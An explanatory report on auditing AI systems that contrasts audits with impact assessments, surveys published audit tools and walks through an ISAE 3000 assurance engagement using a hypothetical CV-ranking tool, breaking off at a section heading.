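# Audit tools for AI systems: governance processes, documentation and verification as the basis of assurance

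## What an AI audit is and how it differs from an impact assessment

In an AI audit, an auditor systematically examines evidence about an AI system, and often about the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An impact assessment is a structured prediction of how a system may affect people, usually made before an organisation builds, buys or deploys it. Governments and companies have adopted both practices because AI systems now influence who gets a job interview, a state benefit or a place in public housing, and the people affected can rarely inspect these systems.

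An audit should provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, to people who cannot check the claim themselves. Shareholders rely on assurance when they read a company's accounts, because they cannot count the stock in the warehouse and an auditor counts some of it for them.

A hypothetical employer receives several thousand job applications a year and buys an AI tool to rank them. The tool scores each CV, and recruiters work through the applications from the highest score down. The vendor advertises that the tool treats men and women alike. The employer has a written rule that a recruiter must read every application before anyone rejects it. A rejected applicant, the employer's board and the equality regulator would all like to know whether the vendor's claim is true and whether the recruiters follow the rule, but none of them sees the scores or watches the recruiters at work.

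### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. The auditee is the organisation, or the part of one, that the auditor examines. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and they can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policies. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach findings of conformity or nonconformity, then draws a conclusion from all the findings together.

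ISO's list of terms has no word for the people who rely on the result. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for accountants, calls them "intended users" in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). Under that standard, a practitioner gathers enough evidence of good enough quality to express a conclusion. The conclusion has to raise the confidence of someone other than the party responsible for what is being examined, so a report that reassures only the employer's own recruitment department would not qualify.

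The same standard distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone else makes the measurement and the auditor checks it, from direct engagements, in which the auditor makes the measurement. In an attestation engagement, for example, a vendor might publish the average scores of men and women, and the auditor would check whether the figures are right. In both types, the auditor looks for misstatements, which include omissions as well as wrong numbers, whether intentional or not.

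*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the research, emphasises that an audit compares past or present behaviour with a baseline fixed beforehand. If an auditor finds that women score four points lower than men on average, that measurement becomes an audit finding only when a law, a contract or a policy settles how large a gap is acceptable. Mökander also allows the subject of an audit to be a person, an organisation, a technical system or some combination. This suits the employer's case, since software produces the scores and people make the rejections.

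An audit also requires existing records of decisions, systems and processes, as Ayling and Chapman point out in *Putting AI ethics to work*, which compares AI ethics tools with older forms of assessment. If nobody logged which applications the recruiters opened, an auditor a year later cannot tell whether they followed the rule.

### How an impact assessment differs

*AI assurance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes impact assessments as exercises in which developers and other stakeholders use prompts, workshops, documents and discussion to explore how a system will help or harm people. In most assessments, the team identifies risks, ranks them, plans how to reduce them, arranges to monitor them, and communicates the results. If the risks are too great, the right response may be to abandon the project.

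Canada's federal government has a mandatory impact assessment for public bodies. In 2023 it was an online questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, covering topics such as the system's design, the type of decision and the data sources. The answers determine an impact level, which sets the further requirements the department must meet. In Canada the project team itself judges the risks, whereas a process for Britain's National Health Service has a panel of patients, doctors and nurses help judge them. The two groups may well rank the same risks differently, and the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that ranking is subjective. Auditors have less room for subjective judgement because their criteria exist before they start.

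| | Impact assessment | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What might this system do to people, and what should change first? | Did the system or the organisation meet the stated criteria? |
| Timing | Usually before purchase or deployment, with later updates | Usually once the system is in use, for a stated period |
| Criteria | Often open: prompts, lists of possible harms, the values of those taking part | Fixed in advance: a law, a standard, a contract or a policy |
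| Inputs | Plans, vendor information, workshops, views of affected people | Verifiable records, tests, observation, interviews |
| Output | Ranked risks and planned mitigations | Findings and a conclusion |
| Who relies on it | Mainly those deciding whether to go ahead; sometimes regulators and the public | People outside the audited team who cannot check for themselves |
| After a bad result | Redesign, extra safeguards or no deployment | Corrective action, an unfavourable report, possibly a penalty or a lost certificate |

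The employer should carry out an impact assessment before signing a contract with the vendor. The assessors would ask which applicants the tool could disadvantage, such as those with career gaps or foreign qualifications. They would also ask what data the vendor trained the tool on, whether recruiters will still read low-ranked applications when they are busy, and how a rejected applicant could complain. Nobody can answer these questions with certainty at that stage, but the assessment should lead to a decision, perhaps to buy the tool on condition that the employer compares the scores of men and women every quarter.

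An auditor who comes a year later asks narrower questions: whether the quarterly comparisons took place, whether their figures match the tool's own logs, whether a recruiter opened each application before the rejection went out, and whether the results comply with discrimination law. The condition set by the assessment becomes a criterion for the audit. Without such follow-up, an assessment can remain a statement of good intentions. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, gives the example of Facebook, which commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then acted against the recommendations.

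### Two lines of descent

The differences in the table reflect the history of auditing. The word audit comes from the Latin for a hearing, and in Roman times it meant an official examination of accounts given orally. Mökander dates the modern practice to 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited financial statements. The first public accountancy bodies, which certified independent auditors, followed soon after. Workplace safety audits grew out of the factories of the Industrial Revolution in the same century. In the 1980s financial auditors began examining processes that might produce future errors, as well as checking past transactions. Certification to ISO standards is a related practice in which an outside body examines how an organisation manages, for instance, quality or information security, and certifies that it meets the published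 standard.

Impact assessment grew out of planning. Ayling and Chapman trace it to technology assessments and environmental impact statements in the United States. Congress hoped technology assessments would give early warning of the side effects of new inventions, and had an office for this purpose from 1972 to 1995. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969/70 introduced environmental impact statements. Environmental assessments for projects such as roads and dams later gave the public a chance to comment. Privacy impact assessments, modelled on environmental ones, appeared in the mid-1990s. The data protection impact assessment developed from them and is now a central tool of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

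Financial auditors wrote for absent investors who wanted to know whether the books were accurate, while environmental assessors wrote for people who still had a decision to make.

### Where the line blurs

Some organisations carry out impact assessments after deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK separate algorithmic risk assessment, which starts before a system is in use, from algorithmic impact evaluation, which measures effects on a population afterwards. Their example of an evaluation is a Stanford study of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that gives child-welfare staff a risk score when someone reports a concern about a child. The researchers compared outcomes before and after the county introduced the tool. They found moderately better accuracy in the cases that staff chose to investigate, slightly worse accuracy in the cases they screened out, and no large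 or consistent differences by race or age group. Like an audit, the study used evidence of what happened, but it estimated the effect of a policy and did not test the tool against a standard it could pass or fail. It is therefore closer to social research than to either column of the table.

Audits can also take place during development. A company's internal auditors can check before release whether the engineers carried out the tests that company policy requires. The draft EU AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to complete conformity assessments before deployment, and Mökander reads these as the outline of an auditing system "in all but name". Timing therefore does not reliably distinguish an audit from an impact assessment. An auditor can examine an unfinished system if there is already a requirement it should meet and evidence to compare with that requirement.

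Data protection impact assessments and safety audits both use checklists. Suppose a checklist includes the question "Has the tool been tested for sex bias?" In an impact assessment, the project team ticks yes and adds a sentence of explanation. An auditor asks for the test file, finds out who ran the test and on which version of the tool, and may run it again. An auditor who only collects the ticks does little that the auditee could not have done alone. Mökander notes that safety audits have at times become this kind of box-ticking, creating a false sense of security.

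The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that laws also use the word "audit" for very different things. Some use it for an organisation's assessment of its own system, including impact assessments, while others use it for a demanding examination by independent outsiders who can see the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found no common vocabulary, and it treats an audit as a possible part of an impact assessment.

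### Bias audits, technology and process

The most familiar use of the word in AI is the "bias audit", which usually means a technical test of a model or dataset that can supply evidence to an audit. The name comes from a third tradition, the "audit studies" that social scientists have run since the 1950s. These are field experiments that vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people to see how others respond. In the best-known hiring study, which Mökander recounts, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

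Researchers adapted the method to software by feeding a system chosen inputs and comparing the outputs, which requires no access to the code. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through commercial face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that the services misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. A repeat of the test a year later found that error rates for that group had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4% in new versions of all three services, which suggests that a narrow outside test can change what companies do.

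The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK write that bias audits are not audits in the financial sense, since each one tests a specific hypothesis about a particular feature and so reaches only a narrow conclusion. For example, a tool that scores men and women alike may still give older applicants lower scores. The two organisations use the term "regulatory inspection" for a broad examination of a whole system against a regulation. An inspector may use the techniques of a bias audit but also examines documents, the organisation's procedures and how people behave around the system, which requires the auditee's cooperation or legal powers. In 2020, the two organisations could find no developed method for regulators to follow.

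The distinction matters in practice for the hypothetical employer. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, restricts the use of AI in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the previous year. A consultant could correctly calculate the selection rates of men and women without learning whether recruiters read the low-ranked applications.

Mökander makes a similar distinction in different terms. Technology-oriented audits examine the properties and outputs of AI systems. Process-oriented audits examine how the provider governs its work, including how it trains staff, assembles data, tests before release and monitors afterwards. Testing outputs is good at detecting unlawful discrimination, and examining the process can show its cause, such as unrepresentative training data or poor validation. Mökander wants auditors to combine the two approaches and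 complains that the researchers behind each seldom talk to each other.

In one case from the review, a woman with a competitive CV could not find work because a vetting system that many recruiters used had attached a criminal allegation to her file. A data-scraping program had wrongly matched her with someone else who had the same name and postcode. Comparing average scores for men and women would probably have missed this error, because it affected individuals scattered across every group. An auditor who asked how the vendor matched records to people would have been more likely to find it.

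Process evidence is limited because a well-run procedure does not guarantee a good result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that covers both process and outcomes. It takes as a widely accepted premise, without trying to prove it, that better processes cause better outcomes, and notes that a proper test would need long-term studies across many fields. Any claim that an AI system is safe or fair because its developer has sound governance relies on the same premise.

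### Who carries out the audit

Auditors classify audits by the relationship between the auditor and the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines it, and ISO includes certification, statutory and regulatory audits in this category.

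All of these audits could involve the screening tool. The employer's internal audit department checks whether recruiters follow the rule. The employer, as a customer, inspects the vendor's test records under a clause in the contract. An independent firm examines the tool and reports to the public, or a regulator does so under its own powers. ISO counts an audit done "on behalf of" the organisation as first-party, even if an outside consultant stands in for the employer's internal auditors. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for any assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition could include another department of the same company.

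Internal auditors can usually see more, but concern for their colleagues and careers can discourage them from reporting bad news. External auditors are freer to report problems but often lack the data to find them. Mökander holds that even internal auditors need operational independence from the people they examine, and describes the "three lines of defence", a model from financial auditing in which management, internal auditors and external auditors have separate and complementary duties.

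### How strong the conclusion is

Two auditors can examine the same employer and offer different levels of confidence, depending on how much work they did. Accountants' standard terms for these levels are reasonable assurance and limited assurance. Under the IAASB standard, a practitioner providing reasonable assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion. A practitioner providing limited assurance does less work and accepts a higher risk, but must still add more than trivially to the reader's confidence. The practitioner then reports only whether anything has come to their attention that suggests a material misstatement.

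Reasonable and limited assurance can sound alike to a layperson. With reasonable assurance, the employer's auditor might write that, in the auditor's opinion, recruiters read every application before rejection during the year, in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor would write that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise, and may have interviewed only a few managers and looked at a small batch of files. When practitioners cannot obtain the agreed level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the readers, the standard requires them to decline to give a conclusion, or to withdraw where the law allows it.

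The level measures confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes audits of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and extends the idea to four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and takes much of what the company states on trust. At the highest, the auditor should be able to rule out deliberate deception. The difference between error and deception matters for ordinary audits too, because a check that would catch a recruiter's careless mistake may not catch a manager who edits the logs. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at their lowest level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

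### The dispute over words

Writers on AI disagree about how audit and assurance fit together. Kim and colleagues treat audit as a major element of assurance but see three differences. Audits look at outcomes, mostly take place after deployment, and are more punitive, searching for what is wrong. Assurance also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life, and is constructive. In Mökander's terms, they use "audit" only for technology-oriented audits and "assurance" for technology-oriented and process-oriented audits together. They acknowledge that others use "audit" for both. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, for example, describe internal audits that run throughout development, and Abeba Birhane and colleagues describe "ecosystem audits" that include the surrounding processes.

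Kim and colleagues' usage does not fit the accountants' own standard well, although they present it as borrowed from business accounting. The IAASB treats an audit of financial statements as a kind of assurance engagement. Under its standard, an engagement counts as assurance because it combines criteria, evidence and a conclusion for outside users, whether or not it examines processes or takes a friendly attitude. Consulting and advisory work do not count. If a firm spent the year helping the employer repair its screening tool, that would be assurance in the constructive sense that Kim and colleagues favour. An accountant would call it consulting and would want someone else to judge whether the repair had worked.

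## Surveys of the available tools

An employer that wants an audit of its screening tool can choose from hundreds of published checklists, templates, standards and software packages. These are all audit tools in a broad sense, because they help people produce, keep, examine or report on audit evidence. Several research teams have collected such tools and sorted them by purpose, user and stage of work. These inventories can show what people have published and, less reliably, what nobody has. Finding out whether a given tool works requires a different kind of study.

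### From 169 documents to 39 tools

Ayling and Chapman made an early inventory of tools for *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021). They searched between May 2019 and December 2020, when many organisations were publishing ethical principles for AI and there was no legislation specifically for AI systems. They found 169 documents in English through web searches, citations and social media. Many contained only principles or discussion, so they kept just the 39 that a practitioner could apply to a real system, half of them from 2020. These include IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software package for measuring bias, standard contract clauses from the city of Amsterdam, and a game that gets design teams talking about ethics.

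Ayling and Chapman coded 16 of the 39 tools as impact assessments, 16 as audit tools and seven as technical or design tools. All 16 impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire, but only four of the audit tools did. The audit tools relied more on documentation, reporting and governance processes, by which Ayling and Chapman mean administrative procedures that leave verifiable records. The difference follows from timing, since assessors mostly have to ask people about their plans, while auditors have records to inspect.

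Only five tools involved an outside party, including certification standards from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and public resources such as incident databases. Nearly all the others were for self-assessment. Developers, quality assurance staff and product managers applied them, and senior managers read the results. Customers and the public rarely took part in either step. Ayling and Chapman also looked for techniques that environmental assessors use routinely, such as a baseline study, and found them rare or absent. Without a baseline, the employer couldn't know whether women's chances of an interview fell after it adopted the hiring tool or had always been lower.

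*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a close reading of 27 AI ethics toolkits, found that their instructions were similarly narrow. Many toolkits called for involving affected people but then gave technical guidance for individual engineers. They offered little help to an engineer who finds a problem and has to persuade a manager to delay the product.

### How technical tests feed an audit

Ayling and Chapman combined their three groups of tools in a process model. Engineers use technical tools while they design, build and test a system, producing test results, logs and descriptions of data. In the model, these are "auditable artifacts", which supply evidence for impact assessments early in a system's life and for audits later. Model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a model or a dataset in a standard format, can also supply this evidence. Workshop games leave an auditor nothing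 to verify, because they are meant to prompt discussion.

In the employer's case, the vendor might run a fairness package on its ranking model and save the output with the date, the test data and the version number. An auditor could then check whether the recruiters used that version. Without the version number, even a carefully calculated score would be of little use.

Regulation and standards are at the top of the model, but no line connects them to the processes below. Ayling and Chapman deliberately left out the connection because in 2021 organisations used these tools voluntarily and no outsider had the power to question the results. The European Commission had only just proposed its AI law.

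### How much the coding depended on judgement

Ayling and Chapman's even split between impact assessments and audit tools depended on their own classification rule. Because authors used the two terms loosely, Ayling and Chapman ignored the labels and sorted the tools by whether they predicted effects or examined activities already under way. They classed software that measures bias as a technical tool, even where others called its use an audit. They acknowledge that the sorting took judgement and that their team was too small for the usual safeguard of having different people repeat the coding.

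The accepted manuscript also contains some inconsistencies. Its main table marks 13 of the 16 audit tools as using documentation, but the axis of the matching bar chart stops at ten. One passage also refers to 35 tools, although the sample has 39.

The finding about checklists still holds, because the difference is so large. If four of the audit tools without checklists were reclassified as impact assessments, checklists would still appear in 16 of 20 impact assessments and only 4 of 12 audit tools. The totals are less certain. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023) identified 38 impact assessments among 181 documents, more than twice as many as Ayling and Chapman found in a collection of similar size. Both figures may be right, since the two teams searched for different purposes, but neither is a complete count.

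### Tools for each stage of an audit

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, surveyed a much larger collection and interviewed people who do audits. They defined an audit tool as any software, service, framework or other artefact that people use to audit AI systems. They started in August 2022 with 148 tools from sources such as academic audits, news articles and government reports, then searched further in categories with few examples until they stopped finding new kinds of tool. The 2024 version of the study covers 390 tools, and the version published in 2025 covers 435.

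They grouped the tools by the stage of an audit at which someone would use them. The 2024 version gives these counts, which add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages:

| Stage | Tools | Use to an auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Finding systems and harms to investigate | AI Incident Database |
| Standards identification and management | 184 | Choosing the principles and norms to apply | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
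| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Getting controlled access to a company's models or data | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
| Data collection | 42 | Gathering evidence without relying on that access | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Measuring and explaining a system's behaviour | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| Audit communication | 2 | Presenting results to a wider audience | Google's Facets |
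| Advocacy | 13 | Organising a response to the harms found | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The employer could therefore find dozens of ways to compare men's and women's scores, but a rejected applicant would find very little help in finding out that software had ranked the application, or in doing anything about it.

The standards category is large partly because its definition includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, a type of material that Ayling and Chapman excluded. Without them it would have 109 tools, fewer than performance analysis. The shortages in other categories are less likely to be a product of the method, since the researchers searched again in the categories with few tools. Their collection still consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations. They found nothing new through translated searches, including on the Chinese search engine Baidu,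 but they expect that tools in other languages exist. An audit firm's private software would also be missing unless the firm had advertised it.

Access probably explains much of the imbalance. A charity or ministry can publish principles without seeing anyone's system, and a developer can run fairness software on its own model. Transparency infrastructure requires a company to give outsiders access, and Ojewale and colleagues found that for-profit organisations had built three quarters of it but only 19% of the data collection tools. Non-profits, academics and government agencies had built most of the data collection tools. Harms discovery is also difficult because outsiders often do not know which organisations use AI or for what.

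### What auditors said they lacked

The same team held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, government agencies and newsrooms. They recruited participants through their professional networks and referrals, mostly in North America, so the interviews are better evidence of the kinds of problems auditors face than of how common each one is.

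Lack of access to data was among the most frequent complaints. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one civil society auditor said. Another participant said that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for the interfaces researchers used to collect posts. Platforms that do grant access often require auditors to explain beforehand what they intend to study, and some participants feared that this compromised the audit, since a company could then prepare the data accordingly.

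Many external auditors therefore collected data themselves. Journalists wrote web scrapers and had to keep repairing them. Selenium, a general-purpose program for controlling a web browser, was among the most popular code repositories in the survey. Auditors use it to imitate visits by different users. Many of the tools auditors use may thus never be labelled "audit tools", and a search for that label will tend to miss them.

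The interviews also suggest that the 184 standards tools are less useful than their number implies. Auditors found many of the frameworks too vague to apply, while others covered fairness but neglected privacy or explainability. Staff at one government agency had to assemble a set of open-source tools themselves, which took expertise that other public bodies may not have. An interviewee at a technology company wanted regulators to set out a legal minimum, then precise and technically feasible ways to meet it, then best practice for those who wished to go further. A startup employee described a cultural gap between compliance staff and engineers that another checklist would do little to close.

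*Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), a workshop paper that draws on the same interviews, points out that many evaluation tools work in only one language. Its author's team built benchmarks in six languages and found that language models' performance did not carry over reliably from one language to another. If the employer receives CVs in several languages, a test that finds no problems with the English ones could miss problems with the rest.

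### Audits of whole systems

A tool can also work as intended but test the wrong thing. Suppose the vendor checks its ranking model on neatly typed text and finds no bias. In use, a separate program extracts the text from applicants' files and garbles some layouts, and the employer's recruitment software hides everyone who scores below 50. Good applicants whose text was garbled may then score too low for the employer to see them, even if each part does what its maker promised.

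*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. It attributes them in large part to control software that went into service without adequate review and to pilots who had not been trained to deal with its errors. Davis, Martin and Moon looked for audits that would catch failures of this kind, which they call system integration audits. They take the idea from aerospace, where such audits are mandatory. Independent auditors there follow a traceable process under a standard or certification scheme, and they test the whole system when the possible fault lies in the whole system.

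The researchers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents of their own, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened 2,791 and kept 58. Of these, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common field of application, at 34.5%, followed by hiring at 12.1%, or about seven documents. The 58 documents covered connections between components, between a system and its surroundings, and between several systems. Many of the audits lacked features that other industries expect, and what the auditors could examine depended heavily on the information and resources they had.

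The choice of sources affects these results. Davis and colleagues left out ISO and IEEE standards, which they considered inaccessible or underdeveloped, although IEEE standards were among the few tools with outside verification in the 2021 inventory. They also required a form of the word "audit" to appear near a term for AI, so work by engineers who test whole systems under another name would not appear. The review dates from August 2026, but its database searches could not find anything published after November 2024.

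Davis and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed on which documents to include 82% of the time for the first 50. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because reviewers will often agree when most documents are plainly irrelevant. Two people who each rejected nine documents in ten at random would also agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The reviewers were certainly not guessing, and they discussed their disagreements, but the percentage alone cannot show that another team would have chosen the same 58 documents.

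### Whether the tools work

It is hard to tell from an inventory whether the tools are even used. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* was meant to cover toolkits that practitioners had adopted, but the researchers could not confirm adoption. They estimated it from search rankings, code repository activity and one researcher's knowledge of the industry, and dropped seven candidates that seemed little used.

Evidence of results is scarcer still. In a 2025 review of responsible-AI tools, Kuehnert and colleagues found that about two thirds came with no evidence of usability or effectiveness. A fairness checklist is usable if the employer's staff can complete it in half an hour without confusion, but it is effective only if completing it changes what they do, for example by leading them to find and fix a filter that would have excluded people with career breaks. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for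 Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated such tools and found that most tested usability, with little attention to whether the tools changed how people develop AI. Together, the two reviews suggest that far fewer than a third of tools have evidence of effectiveness. The others may still work, but an auditor has no good reason to rely on them untested.

*Ethics as a Service* (2021) warns that these tools may set the standard for judging AI systems without having been tested themselves, and that developers can pick whichever tool embodies the most convenient reading of a principle. Fairness, for instance, has several mathematical definitions, so a vendor free to choose among packages could run three and publish the most flattering result. This kind of selection gets easier as more tools reach the market.

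Official backing does not guarantee quality either. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed tools published by governments and international organisations, including a procurement process from Chile, testing software from Singapore and scoring systems from Canada and Dubai. Some of the tools featured "off-label" measurement methods, the report's term for methods applied outside the purpose or setting that suits them. A score from such a method looks simple and can give officials false confidence, particularly when it comes without instructions for interpreting it.

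Kaye and Dixon recommend that publishers of governance tools document them properly, put them through quality review, and check for conflicts of interest. Bias-testing software would be fairly easy to review. A reviewer could take a set of applications, lower the women's scores by a known amount, and see whether the software reports the right gap. A checklist is harder to test, because the reviewer would have to compare the decisions of organisations that use it with those of similar organisations that do not.

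## How an audit is carried out, step by step

After choosing a set of tools, an auditor has to turn their output into a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard that defines reasonable and limited assurance, gives accountants a general procedure for this. It covers subjects as different as sustainability reports and compliance with a law. Non-accountants may also use it if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. Certification audits follow separate rules.

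ISAE 3000 has no chapter on AI, so for now an auditor of an AI system has to apply its general text. Non-binding guidance from IAASB (2021) covers ten common difficulties in applying the standard to non-financial reports. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board discussed adding AI assurance to its catalogue of technology matters in June 2026. Its staff are also studying the kinds of engagement that practitioners carry out under the standard, with recommendations due in December.

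Suppose the hypothetical employer publishes a statement that, last year, a manager signed off every update to the ranking model before the update went live, a recruiter opened every application before anyone rejected it, and staff compared men's and women's scores each quarter. The employer's board asks an audit firm for reasonable assurance on the statement.

### Accepting the work

The firm has to decide whether it can take the job. Its team must know enough about auditing and hiring software, and it must be independent. The accountants' code of ethics requires independence of mind and in appearance, and it lists five kinds of threat to an auditor's principles: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. If the firm helped design the sign-off procedure last spring, it would be reviewing its own work. If the employer supplies a third of the firm's fees, the partner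 in charge may hesitate to report bad news. In either case, the firm must decline the job unless it has safeguards that would satisfy a reasonable and informed outsider.

The standard also allows the auditor to accept the job only if the criteria are suitable and available to readers of the report, the evidence can realistically be obtained, and the engagement has a rational purpose. If the employer offers the work on condition that the auditor stays away from the vendor's release logs, and the auditor expects to reach no conclusion without them, the auditor must refuse unless a law compels the engagement. Lack of access was among the most frequent complaints of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed, so an auditor who followed this rule strictly would probably turn down a lot of AI work.

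### Fixing the scope, period and criteria

The firm and the employer then agree terms in writing, usually in an engagement letter. They settle which version of the tool, which vacancies and which months the audit covers. The IAASB notes that assurance about a whole period is generally harder to obtain than about a single date. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the sign-off procedure exists today, but needs records from January to December to conclude that people followed it all year.

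Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool is fair" would fail, because two competent auditors could measure fairness differently and reach opposite answers. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases over three months. A workable criterion for the sign-off claim is that a manager who did not request the update recorded approval in the change log before release. Because the choice of criteria can decide the result, the report has to identify them. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can report on that part, and may need to state that the conclusion does not cover the rest.

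The auditor also considers materiality, meaning whether an error could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. A misspelt name on an approval is not material, but a missing approval for an update that changed how the tool scores career gaps could be. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what readers need to know, not on how much work the auditor does.

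Once work has begun, the employer cannot switch to a weaker form of assurance just because the early results look bad. The auditor may agree to new terms only with a reasonable justification, and even then must not disregard evidence already collected.

### Assessing where failure is likely

Auditors divide the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that the statement is wrong, leaving aside the employer's controls. It might be high here because the vendor often sends urgent updates during the graduate recruitment season. Control risk is the chance that the employer's controls fail to prevent or catch the error, perhaps because the software lets a vendor engineer release an update without approval. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can directly influence only detection risk, so the higher the other two appear, the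 more testing the audit needs. Under the standard, assessing these risks is a matter of judgement, and nobody is expected to calculate them precisely.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and check whether the employer has put them in place. Asking staff is not enough, so the auditor might also follow one update from the vendor's request to its release, looking at each screen and record involved. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor considers the process used to produce the statement but often does not study the controls.

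### Planning the tests

A test of controls checks whether a procedure such as sign-off operated as described throughout the period. A substantive test checks the reported fact itself, for example by recomputing the quarterly score comparison from the tool's logs. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must test controls when planning to rely on them, or when other tests alone cannot supply enough evidence. The second condition applies to the claim about recruiters. Nobody can tell from a CV whether someone opened it last March, so the auditor depends on the software that logs each opening and must test whether it does so reliably.

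The auditor can discuss the timetable with the employer but should not reveal which weeks or files the tests will cover, because staff could tidy up those records beforehand.

In August 2026 IAASB (2026) proposed revised standards for financial audits. The revisions would clarify the roles of tests of controls and substantive tests, and tighten the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are open until 15 December 2026. These standards do not bind someone auditing a hiring tool, but ISAE 3000 allows practitioners to use the financial audit standards for guidance.

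### Gathering the evidence

The standard lists seven ways of gathering evidence, and an auditor usually combines several.

| Method | Use in the employer's audit | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the approval records | Someone may have completed them afterwards |
| Interview | Ask the manager how sign-off works | People describe the official procedure, or forget |
| Observation | Watch the manager review an update | People take more care while an auditor watches |
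| Outside confirmation | Ask the vendor for its own list of releases | The outsider may be careless or have an interest |
| Recalculation | Recompute the quarterly averages | The sums may be right but the data incomplete |
| Repeating a procedure | Run the manager's pre-release checks again on an old update | The old version may no longer exist |
| Analytical procedures | Compare monthly numbers of updates and approvals | A mismatch does not reveal its cause |

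Some of these methods produce more reliable evidence than others. The IAASB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it exists as a document. A note written during a meeting is usually better evidence than a participant's later account of it. Records from inside the organisation are more reliable if the controls over them work. Evidence that meets these criteria is harder for the auditee to distort, whether deliberately or through poor memory. An interview is weak evidence that sign-offs happened, but it may be the quickest way to learn that the procedure fails when the manager is on holiday.

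The rules have exceptions. The vendor is outside the employer, but it has a product to sell and may not volunteer that it skipped the approval step. An outside source can also be badly informed.

Senior managers must confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information they know of, but this confirmation is never enough on its own and does not replace any other test. An auditor may accept records as genuine unless the engagement is about authenticity or there is reason to doubt them. This seems safer for an invoice, which has a counterpart in another company's books, than for a log file that the auditee's own administrator can edit.

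Few accountants could rerun a ranking model, so the firm would probably bring in a machine-learning specialist. The firm must check the specialist's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the field to agree what the work should cover, and judge whether the work is adequate. If the specialist played a large part in producing the employer's figures, there may be no adequate safeguard. The firm alone remains responsible for the conclusion. In January 2026, the IAASB explained its narrow amendments on the use of outside experts (IAASB, 2026), and The Accountant lists ISAE 3000 among the four standards they affect.

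### Weighing the evidence

The auditor judges whether there is enough evidence and whether it is good enough. Higher risk calls for more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed. However, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. If ten recruiters say they read every application, but all have the same reason to say so, their statements add little to what one recruiter's would show. A server log consistent with their statements adds much more because it is a different kind of source.

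When sources conflict, the auditor must resolve the conflict rather than choose the more convenient source. If the change log shows an approval on 3 May and the manager's calendar shows a holiday that week, the auditor needs to find out who made the log entry, then reconsider the other entries in that log. The auditor gives evidence against the statement as much weight as evidence for it. If the manager will not confirm something in writing, the auditor treats that refusal as evidence too.

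### A test of controls on 59 updates

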